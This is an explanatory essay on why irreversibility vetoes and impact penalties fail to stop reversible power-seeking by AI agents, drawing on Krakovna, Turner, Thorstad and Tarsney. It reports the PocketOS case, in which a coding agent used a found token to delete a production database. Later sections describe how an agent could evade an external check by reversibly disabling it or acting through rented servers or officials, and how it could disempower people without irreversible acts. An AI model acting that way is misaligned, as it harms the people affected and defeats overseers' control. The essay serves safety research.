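# Why Reversible Power-Seeking Escapes Irreversibility Vetoes

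## Irreversibility vetoes, reachability and power

An irreversibility veto is a rule that blocks an AI agent's action if it would leave too much beyond the agent's reach afterward. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Researchers in that field wanted robots to learn without wrecking themselves. Developers now write similar rules for software agents, which run commands and call online services on a user's behalf.

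While working on a company's systems, such an agent might delete the only copy of the customer database, or it might rent twenty extra servers on a contract that it could cancel the next day. A veto blocks the deletion because no command can bring the records back. It allows the rental because a few commands can restore the old arrangement, with only a day's rent lost. This is sensible if lost data is the only worry. But the servers also expand what the agent can do next, and an agent with more computing power, money or access may be more dangerous to other people. Can a check for irreversibility address that danger?

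Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, said the agent did this with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* adds that Crane later confirmed the data had been recovered, though more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends partly on who is trying to reverse it. The definitions that follow count only the states that the agent itself can return to.

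### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state, which might include which files exist, which servers are running and how much money is in an account. The agent picks an action, and the world moves to a next state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to what happened. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the best policy collects the most reward on average.

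Later rewards usually count for less. The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 three steps away counts as about 97 now.

Most of the work on side effects also needs a "do nothing" action, or no-op. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Such an action is easy to supply in a small simulated world, but Krakovna (2018) concedes in *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the same research, that it may not exist or may mean little outside one.

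### Reachability

Reachability measures how surely and how soon the agent could get from one state to another if it tried its best. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

π is a policy, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor used only to calculate R. 𝔼 is the average over chance outcomes, and the maximum is taken over all policies. R is therefore the highest discounted reward an agent could expect if it received 1 for arriving at y and nothing for anything else. R is 1 if the agent is already at y, and 0 if no policy ever reaches y, since N is then infinite.

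When γᵣ = 1, there is no discounting, so R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching the target state, however long that takes. In a deterministic environment, R is 1 if the state is reachable and 0 otherwise.

The plain unreachability test turns this into a score for damage. It takes a baseline, the state with which the result of an action is compared, and computes 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from where the agent now is. Suppose that cancelling the servers takes three commands, and add a third case in which the agent wipes a database that has a backup. Restoring it also takes three commands, and the attempt works four times in five and otherwise fails for good. With the old arrangement as the baseline, the scores are:

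| Action | Unreachability at γᵣ = 0.99 | Unreachability without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Rent servers, cancellable in three steps | 0.03 | 0 |
| Wipe a database with an unreliable backup | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| Delete the only copy | 1 | 1 |

A fully reversible action incurs no penalty without discounting. Discounting adds a small penalty that depends on how long the action takes to undo. The number of servers the agent rented does not affect the penalty, provided that three commands cancel them all.

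The test also doesn't distinguish between degrees of irreversible damage. Breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both score 1, so once an agent has broken one, the test gives it no reason to spare the others. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small grid world where a box blocks the way to a goal. The short route pushes the box permanently into a corner. The longer route pushes it to a place from which the agent can still move it. Both are strictly irreversible, because the agent ends up on the far side of the box and cannot restore both its own position and the box's. The unreachability penalty was therefore at its maximum on either route, and the agent took the short one whichever baseline the researchers used.

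Two finer measures were meant to fix this. Relative reachability averages the loss of reachability over all states, while attainable utility is based on how much reward the agent could collect under a range of other reward functions.

### Which state to compare with

The obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works well if only the agent changes its environment. Otherwise, the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, an example from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019).

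An agent penalized for the effects of other people's actions has a reason to prevent those actions. Krakovna and colleagues call this fault interference, and they tested for it in a miniature simulated sushi restaurant. A belt moves a dish one square after each of the agent's actions, and a human eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for every state it can no longer reach scores higher if it knocks the dish off before the human can eat it. With the starting-state baseline, the agents using relative reachability and attainable utility penalties did this.

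The plain unreachability penalty did not cause interference in that test because the starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did. The penalty was therefore always 1 and did not affect the agent's choice. Krakovna had reported in June 2018 that an agent with a reversibility penalty did remove the dish, so the result seems to depend on the details of the set-up.

The inaction baseline prevents interference by using the state that would have followed if the agent had never acted. The human would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent is not penalized for it. All the penalties that used this baseline came close to the best possible score in the restaurant environment.

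The problem now arises when the agent does something good. In another of the grid worlds, a vase travels along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the imagined history used as the baseline, nobody rescues the vase and it breaks. After a rescue, the discounted penalty therefore applies at every step for as long as the vase stays whole. The agent scores highest by lifting the vase off, collecting the points, and putting it back on the belt to be smashed. This is called offsetting, and the agent with the discounted unreachability penalty learned to do it. The agent without discounting did not, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the rescue incurred no penalty and there was nothing to offset.

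Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove that incentive. This baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, with everything before that action unchanged. The penalty therefore compares rescuing the vase with not rescuing it only once, at the step when the rescue also earns its reward. From the next step on, the baseline includes the intact vase, so smashing it would not reduce the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues found no offsetting under this baseline with any of their penalties. By the same logic, servers that the agent rented yesterday are part of the baseline for its actions today.

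A comparison only one step ahead misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the time of the comparison, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The remedy is to continue both histories with the agent idle and compare them later. Cases where doing nothing is itself a disaster have no such easy remedy. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, a moment of inaction means a crash, and coffee spilled over the seats doesn't count as a loss compared with a crash. Krakovna and colleagues raise this example and suggest a better default, such as following the road, but admit that such a default is hard to define for every task.

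### Vetoes and penalties

Any of these scores can serve as a veto or as an impact penalty. A veto forbids every action whose score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. An impact penalty uses the score to reduce the agent's reward, and the agent weighs that reduction against the task. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

Krakovna and colleagues explain the difference with an omelette. A robot told to make one has to break eggs, and nobody can unbreak an egg. A rule that the starting state must always remain reachable therefore forbids the omelette, no matter how high the reward for it. A robot that carries boxes past a vase is in another position, since it can walk round the vase and lose only a little time. Their penalty is meant to tell the two cases apart. At each step the agent receives

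$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where r is the task reward for action a in state s, d is the deviation of the resulting state from its baseline s′, and β sets how heavily deviation weighs. Suppose that β is 10 and d is 1 for breaking anything. An omelette worth 50 still leaves 40, so the robot cooks. A short cut through the vase that saves one point of time leaves the robot nine points worse off, so it goes round. The price of this flexibility is that a large enough reward buys any amount of damage.

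Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, built both a penalty and a veto from the same estimate of reversibility. They trained a network to guess which of two observations came first. When the order is easy to guess, the step between them is probably hard to reverse. One of their algorithms turns this estimate into a negative reward, which the agent accepts when the task reward is large enough. The other rejects any proposed action whose estimated reversibility falls below a threshold and samples again until one passes. They recommend the second algorithm for settings where designers want to ban irreversible behaviour entirely.

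For the rented servers, the choice between a veto and a discounted penalty matters little. A veto with any threshold above 0.03 does not block their use. A discounted penalty with β at 10 subtracts 0.3 points, less than any worthwhile use of the servers would gain.

The veto is the older of the two designs. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observed that most learning algorithms rely on the assumption that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", which is false for a model helicopter that crashes. They allowed only policies from which the agent, if recalled at any moment, could still return to its home state with at least a set probability. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, had the agent learn a second policy for returning to the start. If this reset policy's estimated chance of getting back after an action is too low,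 the agent does not take the action and the reset policy takes over. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78 per cent without lengthening the task. Their intuition is that reversible sequences of actions are safe because the agent can always undo them. That is a fair assumption for their simulated robots, which could at worst run off a cliff or knock a puck out of reach, with no people present whom a reversible action could harm.

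### Power and resources

Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from one's current position. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives this definition and proves theorems about when optimal policies lead towards power. Money gives power because it helps with many different aims. A person under physical restraint has little power because almost any aim becomes harder to pursue. An action is power-seeking if it leads to states in which the agent has more power, whether or not the agent is ambitious or malicious.

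Resource-gaining steps are therefore of interest. These are actions that add to the agent's money, compute, access or influence as a means to something else. Self-Aware Systems (2013), the site of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it would play better with money for chess books and tutors, so acquiring both becomes a subgoal. The site extends the example to breaking into computers and robbing banks, which goes well beyond what a need for chess books supports. But the more modest claim, that the robot would seek computing power and money, is hard to dispute, and the same subgoals would arise if its task were protein folding or tax returns.

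Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) formalize this reason in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. In their model, an agent's possible actions in each region of the world depend on the resources it allocates there, and it can leave any resource unused. Extra resources "can only lead to more freedom of action", so the agent takes them unless its goals give it a specific reason to refrain. They claim this only to the extent that such simple models fit reality. A real server costs money and has to be kept secure, so it may not be worth having for a small task.

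The PocketOS deletion began with the agent gaining a resource. According to Crane's account in Financial Express, the agent hit a credential mismatch, searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know it could also be used to delete stored data. Taking the token did no damage, and the agent could have discarded it immediately. A veto on irreversible actions would therefore have applied to the deletion, but not to the earlier step of acquiring the token that made it possible.

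## The argument, premise by premise

The general argument behind the case of the PocketOS token has four premises:

1. An irreversibility veto reacts only to lost reachability.
2. The agent can usually undo a resource gain.
3. The gain leaves at least as much within the agent's reach as doing nothing would have.
4. Some such gains endanger other people.

The veto therefore lets some dangerous steps pass. This conclusion leaves open how often agents will take such steps and how much harm will result.

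The premises hold better for some resources than for others, so it helps to test them on four cases. An agent might rent computing power, earn money by selling translations, obtain administrator credentials that let it change settings and permissions across a company's systems, or gain influence over public officials who have come to rely on its advice.

| Gain | How the agent could give it up | What may stay behind | Possible danger to others |
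|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | Cancel the contract | Fees paid, results already calculated | Attacks on other computer systems |
| Earned money | Refund it or give it away | Work that the customer has already used | Bribes |
| Administrator credentials | Delete them | Whatever the agent read while it had them | Exposure of private records, weakened security |
| Influence over officials | Stop advising | Decisions the officials have already made | Decisions that serve the agent's task at the public's expense |

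### What the veto reacts to

The first premise follows almost directly from the definition of a veto, which has no separate term for money, permissions or trust. Acquiring these affects the score only if it makes some state unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues point out that relative reachability is zero whenever the agent can reach every state at least as well as it could from the baseline, so being able to reach more makes no difference.

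Some checks that resemble irreversibility vetoes don't satisfy this premise. For example, a veto based on two-way scoring counts increases in what the agent can reach as well as decreases. It can block a step that gains resources, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

A veto that relies on a learned estimate, such as Grinsztajn and colleagues' network for guessing the order of two observations, may also depend on what agents usually did in the training data. Suppose those agents often rented servers and never cancelled them. The network could then tell the order from the number of servers, and it would probably rate renting as hard to reverse, although cancelling takes three commands. The veto would therefore block the rental. If the agents had cancelled regularly, it would let the same rental through.

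### Whether the agent can give the resource back

The premise that an agent can undo a resource gain is strongest for rented compute, because the agent can cancel the contract and return to the old arrangement, minus the fee. Earning money is harder to undo. An agent that has sold a translation can refund the price, but the customer has already read the translation. Giving up the money is always possible but does not always restore the situation before the sale.

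An agent can delete its administrator credentials in a moment, but doing so does not erase what it learned by using them. If it read the payroll, it still knows what everyone earns. Unlike a person, a software agent may be able to erase its own notes, but it can no longer erase every copy once it has sent the figures to anyone else.

Influence is slow to build and easy to lose, so an agent can give it up at any time by offering obviously bad advice. But if the agent uses its influence to get an official to follow harmful advice and the official finds out, the trust may never come back, and the veto may count that as a loss. If the official never finds out, the agent keeps the trust and there is no such loss to count. So the veto would be more likely to react to manipulation that the official discovers than to manipulation that goes unnoticed.

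Strictly speaking, no action is ever fully undone. After the agent cancels the servers, the clock shows a later time, the provider has a record of the contract, and the agent remembers it. One might object that the rental is therefore irreversible, but harmless actions leave traces too. Suppose the description of a state includes the time. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, doing nothing matches the baseline exactly and scores 0. Any action that changes something has a plain unreachability score of 1, whether the agent rents a server or corrects a typo, because by the time the agent could reverse the change, the clock would have passed the time in the baseline. With the starting state as the baseline, even waiting scores 1.

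Relative reachability handles clocks better, because the agent can still reach almost all later states after reversing the change. But it has the same difficulty with permanent records. If every edit leaves an entry in a log, correcting a typo makes every state with a clean log permanently unreachable.

A usable veto therefore needs a coarser description, in which two situations count as the same state if the files, servers and permissions are the same. Designers also have a practical reason to use one. Krakovna and colleagues say that exact relative reachability is intractable in anything more complex than a grid world, and suggest calculating it over a set of representative states. Under a coarse description, the veto again allows the agent to correct typos, but it also allows the agent to rent servers and take credentials.

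A designer could take a middle course by ignoring clocks and logs but recording whether the agent has ever held administrator credentials. The agent could never reverse that fact, so the veto would block it from taking any credentials. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar proposal, which is to give more weight to states that people particularly want to keep reachable, with the weights perhaps learned from human feedback. This may work well for resources that the designers have thought of. But having once opened a harmless file is just as permanent as having once held credentials. The veto blocks the credentials because the designers judged them dangerous, and a general test for reversibility was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

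### Could undo and would undo

Reachability is a maximum over policies, so it is high whenever some policy leads back to the baseline, even one the agent would never follow. If the agent can cancel at any time, renting servers for an afternoon therefore gets the same score at the moment of renting as renting them for ten years.

The measure also ignores how much reward the agent would lose by going back. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that discounted reachability accounts for time but not reward. A state one step away counts as close even if that step carries a large negative reward. An agent that needs its rented servers to finish a task would lose the task's reward by cancelling them. This loss is a strong reason to expect that the agent won't cancel, but it doesn't affect the score.

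The score also doesn't depend on whether anyone else could take the resource away. Suppose the agent can rent the servers through the company's account, where any manager can cancel them, or through an account whose password only the agent knows. The agent can cancel either contract with three commands, so the plain unreachability score is 0.03 for both. But the managers can stop the agent from using the servers only in the first case. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent couldn't restore the data but somebody else could. A test of the agent's own reachability therefore rates that deletion as worse than renting servers through an account only the agent can close.

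A veto can even prevent the agent from giving a resource back. Suppose an administrator offers the agent credentials once, and the offer lapses if the agent does nothing. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the veto lets the agent accept, because it could delete the credentials and end up exactly where it would have been had the offer lapsed. By the next day, the credentials are part of the baseline. If the agent deletes them now, it can never get them back, so the plain unreachability score is 1 and the veto blocks the same deletion that made it acceptable to take the credentials. A veto that protects only the return to a fixed home state, like Moldovan and Abbeel's, would not have this effect if the agent had no credentials in its home state.

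### Whether as much stays within reach

If we count exact states and ignore delay, the second and third premises are equivalent. An agent that can return to the baseline with certainty can then reach any state that was reachable from the baseline. Conversely, if the gain leaves all of those states within reach, the agent can return to the baseline, because the baseline is one of them.

Discounting adds a small loss, because the agent may have to make a detour. Let x be the state after the gain, y the baseline and z any other state. The agent can always travel from x to z by way of y, so

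$$R(x;z) \geq R(x;y)\,R(y;z)$$

The reachability of any state therefore falls by at most 1 − R(x;y), the plain unreachability score. For the rented servers, no state's reachability falls by more than 0.03.

A change can be irreversible without reducing an agent's options if we count the results the agent can bring about instead of exact states. An agent that has read the payroll cannot make it true that it never did, but it can behave as if it hadn't. Tarsney (2025) uses this idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* to argue that free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can ignore the information and do whatever it could have done without it. Reading the payroll therefore causes no loss of attainable utility if none of the auxiliary reward functions depends on what the agent knows.

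Tarsney also warns that most choices, if not all, close off some possibilities. Once the agent pays a day's rent for the servers, it can't spend that money on anything else. The third premise is therefore rarely strictly true. The veto will still allow the rental if it permits small losses. Otherwise, it will block the rental and anything else that costs money.

### The formal definition of power

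For the veto to pass a gain, the agent only has to keep what it could already reach. Most resources also add to it, and Turner and colleagues, in their paper on optimal policies, give a way to measure this. They define the power of a state s as

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_r(s,\gamma) - r(s)\right]$$

D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and r is a reward function drawn from it. V* is the largest total discounted reward that the agent could collect from s if it pursued r. The formula subtracts r(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change it. A reward of 1 at every later step would add up to γ/(1−γ), so the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that the agent could obtain from its current state if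 it perfectly pursued a randomly chosen goal.

For example, suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. If the agent can stay in only one of the two states and has to leave the other after each visit, its POWER is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

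Their theorems compare states like these without assuming a particular distribution of rewards. Suppose state A has a copy of all the options at state B, so that relabelling some states turns every path from B into a path from A. For any distribution over reward functions, consider all the ways of reassigning the rewards among the states. Whenever an assignment gives B more POWER, swapping the rewards according to the relabelling gives A more. So at least as many assignments give A more POWER as give B more. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by saying that states with more options have more power for "most" reward functions.

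They prove a similar result for actions. Under certain conditions, an action that keeps more options open tends to lead to more POWER and to be optimal. For example, they suggest that when a robot crosses a room with a vase in it, optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. A veto on lost reachability protects the vase for the same reason. An agent can therefore often avoid irreversible losses and seek power at the same time by keeping its options open.

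### Where the theorem does not fit reversible gains

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the rented servers. Turner and colleagues also prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1−γ) times the range of possible rewards. If renting and cancelling each took one step, γ were 0.99 and rewards lay between 0 and 1, the servers could raise the agent's POWER by at most 0.01. The increase is small because an agent that can rent servers whenever it likes already has almost all the power they would give it.

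This is a serious difficulty for anyone who calls renting servers power-seeking in the formal sense. But the argument against the veto requires only that the agent can return from the gain to the baseline, not that it can get from the baseline to the gain. The agent can always delete the credentials that an administrator offers only once, but it can never obtain them if it lets the offer lapse. Accepting them might therefore greatly increase its POWER, and the veto would still let it accept. An official's trust may work the same way, since an agent can throw it away at any time but may get only one chance to earn it.

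A small increase in POWER can also be dangerous. When γ is close to 1, the measure gives little weight to delay, so an agent already running a thousand servers may score only slightly higher than one that could rent them next week. But only the agent already running them can use them to overwhelm a hospital's network tonight.

The result about actions has a similar restriction. To show that one action leads to more POWER than a second, Turner and colleagues assume that the agent can't return to its starting point after taking the second. An agent that waits is usually still at its starting point and can rent the servers tomorrow, so the result does not cover the choice between renting and waiting. It fits decisions in which each choice rules out the other, and a decision about an expiring offer may be one of them.

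Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents accumulate resources at other people's expense when they care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. They also say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

### Thorstad's criticisms and Tarsney's partial defence

Two papers by the philosopher David Thorstad, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), focus on the gap between the theorems and the conjecture. He argues that power can be useful for many goals without agents being likely to pursue it, let alone to pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He gives the example that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares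 about other people and the rule of law.

Thorstad's most damaging criticism concerns the reassigned rewards. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It will choose shutdown, even though many reassignments of those values would favour staying on. Thorstad concludes that the number of reassignments is little help in predicting what an agent will do, because the agent acts on the values it has. The number would matter if training could easily have produced one of the other assignments, and that depends on how people design and train agents. Thorstad gives the example of someone who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most reassignments of moral value would rank another option above helping, but this is no reason to think a reasonably decent person will harm her.

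Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They note that some reassignments may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a claim about the difficulty of design and doesn't follow from the theorems.

Thorstad also argues that the results depend too much on how one counts states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If agents would in fact go there, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the states in Dreamland are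 all much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the argument that agents will avoid shutdown loses its basis too.

Relative reachability averages over states, so it too can depend on how designers divide the world into states. If they split one state into a thousand similar ones, losing them all counts for far more than losing the original. But if no state becomes less reachable, the average loss is zero however the designers divide them. So the criticism doesn't apply to a fully reversible gain when the score ignores delay.

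Tarsney agrees with the critics that earlier work had not given a satisfactory general proof, and tries to rescue part of the idea. He imagines an agent that chooses between branches of a decision tree and maximizes expected utility. Its goals are random, meaning no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it prefers. Each branch offers the agent a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. If one branch offers all the lotteries of another and some more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute come close to expanding an agent's options in this way, though he admits that treating them as useful for every goal idealizes a good deal.

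His version fits this argument more closely, because the premise that a gain leaves at least as much within reach is almost the claim that one set of lotteries includes the other. It also gives a sensible answer for the rented servers. If the agent could rent them tomorrow on equally good terms, renting and waiting would offer the same lotteries, so the result would give no reason to expect the agent to rent today.

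Tarsney is cautious about how much his results predict. Real choices can rarely be ranked this way, because each option usually offers something the other doesn't. He also proves that no notion of power that most goals favour can rank every pair of options. He expects such results to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Random goals represent our ignorance of what an agent wants, so his results don't remove Thorstad's objection that designers choose goals rather than drawing them at random. Tarsney says it is unclear whether aligning AI agents will be hard.

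None of this affects the claim about scoring. Cancelling the servers takes three commands whether or not agents tend to seek power, and the plain unreachability score depends only on those commands. The theorems matter for how often an agent would take a resource without being told to, and whether it would later give it up. If Thorstad is right, fewer agents may take dangerous steps than Turner and colleagues suspect, but a veto would still fail to block those steps.

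### Whether the gain endangers other people

The fourth premise is also weaker than the claims Thorstad attacks, because it requires only that some resource gains endanger someone. For example, a user could tell an agent to obtain credentials in order to steal from a company, and the agent would not need any general tendency to seek power.

The four cases differ in how directly they lead to harm. Rented servers and money are harmless until the agent uses them. Credentials may lead to harm sooner, because merely looking at private records can violate someone's privacy. Influence can affect people who have never dealt with the agent, since an official's decision may apply to a whole city.

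An agent may also take resources from others it cares about to some degree. Thorstad restates a theorem showing this from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of regions and resources. Suppose the best and worst states of a region differ by at most c in value to the agent. If the agent could gain more than c elsewhere by taking the region's resources, its best policy never leaves the region alone. Thorstad answers that this is an ordinary trade-off, and that designers could simply give great weight to the region where people live. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the outcome is inevitable, but the fourth premise is still true even if only some designers get the weights wrong.

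Thorstad is more optimistic about agents built on language models, because they show a good understanding of morality. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person a tumour to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. An answer in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent will do with access to real systems. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, so it could evidently recognize those principles and still break them.

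### Whether the veto would catch the last step

One might expect the veto to prevent catastrophe even if it lets an agent gather resources. Thorstad describes the feared catastrophe as the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which is by definition irreversible. On this view, an agent might collect servers, credentials and influence, but the veto would block whatever step made its control permanent.

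This objection is strong if the veto is part of the agent's own decision rule, because the agent then applies the veto to every action it considers, however powerful it has become. If its estimates of reachability are accurate, it will not destroy the only copy of a land registry or poison a reservoir beyond repair.

But a takeover can be permanent for its victims without being irreversible for the agent. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. People may be dominated, meaning that AI agents have illegitimate power over them; incapacitated, meaning that they can no longer build a flourishing life; or disenfranchised, meaning that they no longer influence the decisions that shape civilization. An agent that abolished elections could perhaps restore them the next day, although the citizens might have no way to remove the agent. The veto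 would block a takeover that required killing people, but it might allow one that only took away their control.

The agent could also do harm by stopping work. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, doing nothing always scores zero, the same weakness that appeared with the car on the winding road. Suppose a town has come to depend on the agent to run its water pumps. If the agent stops sending commands, the pumps stop, but this does not trigger the veto. The agent can therefore threaten the town without proposing an action that the veto would block.

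The objection is much weaker if the veto is an outside check, such as a separate program that inspects each command before it runs. An agent with administrator credentials may be able to turn that program off. One more command would turn it back on, so the shutdown is reversible, and a check that tests only reachability will allow it. The agent can then delete the land registry without being checked. Commands that run on rented servers may also bypass the check, and an official or a paid contractor could carry out the irreversible step for the agent. Designers can forbid any change to the check and keep its password to themselves, but they would then be restricting the agent's access directly, and they would need similar restrictions for the servers, the money and the officials.

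## How relative reachability and attainable utility are calculated

The plain unreachability score depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, so it can't measure what the agent gains. Relative reachability and attainable utility depend on much more of what the agent could do next. Either could in principle count gains as well as losses, but in their original forms only attainable utility does.

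### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the relative reachability score of the agent's current state, sₜ, compared with the baseline, s′ₜ, as

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z} \max\left(R(s'_t; z) - R(s_t; z),\; 0\right)$$

N is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state z. R(s′ₜ; z) is the reachability of z from the baseline, and R(sₜ; z) is its reachability from the agent's current state. The difference is positive if z has become harder to reach and negative if it has become easier. Taking the maximum with 0 leaves each loss unchanged and sets each gain to 0. Dividing the sum by N gives an average between 0 and 1.

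If the agent can now reach every state at least as well as it could from the baseline, every difference is zero or negative, so every maximum is 0 and the score, which is their average, is also 0. If the agent can reach even one state less well, the score is positive, because no term in the sum can be negative and so no gain elsewhere can cancel the loss.

An agent that has gained a great deal and lost nothing therefore gets the same score as one that did nothing. Making the check stricter doesn't correct this. A veto with a threshold barely above zero still allows the gain, and an impact penalty multiplies the score of zero by β, so the penalty is zero however large β is.

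Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two vases that the agent can break but not mend. There are four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With both vases whole, the agent can reach all four states. Once it has broken the first vase, it can reach only its current state and the one with both broken. It has lost access to two of the four states, so the score without discounting is 1/2. If it breaks the second vase too, it can reach only one state, and the score relative to the state with both vases whole rises to 3/4. The plain unreachability score would be 1 in both cases.

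With discounting, the score for breaking the first vase is (1 + γᵣ)/4, which is just under 1/2 at γᵣ = 0.99. It is below 1/2 because one of the lost states was already a step away. Breaking the vase also brings both remaining states one step closer, but the formula doesn't count these small gains.

### Attainable utility

In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety research podcast, Krakovna described relative reachability as a penalty for eliminating options. She added that reaching a particular state is a special case of doing well by some reward function. Attainable utility uses the more general case.

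Turner and colleagues, in their paper on conservative agency, define the penalty for taking action a in state s as

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{r} \left|\,Q_r(s,a) - Q_r(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

The sum runs over the auxiliary reward functions r, and ∅ is the no-op, the action of doing nothing. Qᵣ is the highest total discounted reward the agent could expect under r if it took a given action now and acted optimally for r afterward. For each r, the formula subtracts the Qᵣ of doing nothing from the Qᵣ of the agent's action. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so a gain of 5 adds as much to the penalty as a loss of 5.

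The size of these numbers is arbitrary. If a designer doubled every auxiliary reward, the best way to pursue each one would stay the same but the penalty would double. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total that the agent could collect after doing nothing:

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{r} Q_r(s,\varnothing)$$

This works if all the auxiliary rewards are positive. The agent's reward then becomes

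$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{SCALE}(s)}\,\text{PENALTY}(s,a)$$

where R is the task reward and λ is a weight that does the same job as β. Suppose a robot is about to knock over a vase to save time, and a designer has given it two auxiliary reward functions. After doing nothing, the robot could collect 10 under the first and 30 under the second. After knocking over the vase, it could collect 4 and 32. PENALTY is 6 + 2 = 8, SCALE is 40, and the ratio is 0.2. At the λ of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues used by default, the robot loses about 0.13 points of reward. A quarter of that comes from the second function, under which the robot is better off than before.

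A loss can't push the ratio of PENALTY to SCALE above 1, because the agent can't lose more than everything it had. In most of Turner and colleagues' test worlds, for example, the run ended when the agent reached its goal. After that it could collect nothing under any auxiliary reward function, so PENALTY equalled SCALE. The agent's reward for reaching the goal was therefore 1 − λ, and with λ above 1 it never finished the task. A gain can push the ratio above 1. If an action triples everything the agent could collect, the ratio is 2, so the penalty is twice as large as for destroying all its options.

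Adding 1 to every auxiliary reward can shrink the ratio of PENALTY to SCALE, even though it gives the agent no new abilities. PENALTY stays the same because the extra amount cancels out, but if the agent runs indefinitely and γ is 0.996, SCALE grows by 250 for each auxiliary reward function. Turner and colleagues mention dividing by the PENALTY of some mild action instead, and they prove that the result doesn't depend on such shifts.

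### Choosing the auxiliary rewards and the weight

The auxiliary reward functions don't need to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, giving each state a reward between 0 and 1. They used 30 by default and found that five were enough in their small grid worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports good results from a single random function in much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Needing so few functions is a practical advantage over relative reachability, which compares every state with every other, or about a million pairs in a world with a thousand states.

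Random functions can work because abilities tend to go together. A broken robot, for example, can't pursue any goal. Turner told AXRP that if an agent preserves its ability to pursue many goals, it may, almost by accident, also preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

The host, Daniel Filan, objected that a broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer use it, and that what the robot can no longer do seems irrelevant. Turner replied that a robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's. He also argued that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how much they can lose. He conceded that a robot's abilities don't always match its owner's, since the robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute. His argument also depends on people still being able to correct the robot, and some gains in power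 put that at risk.

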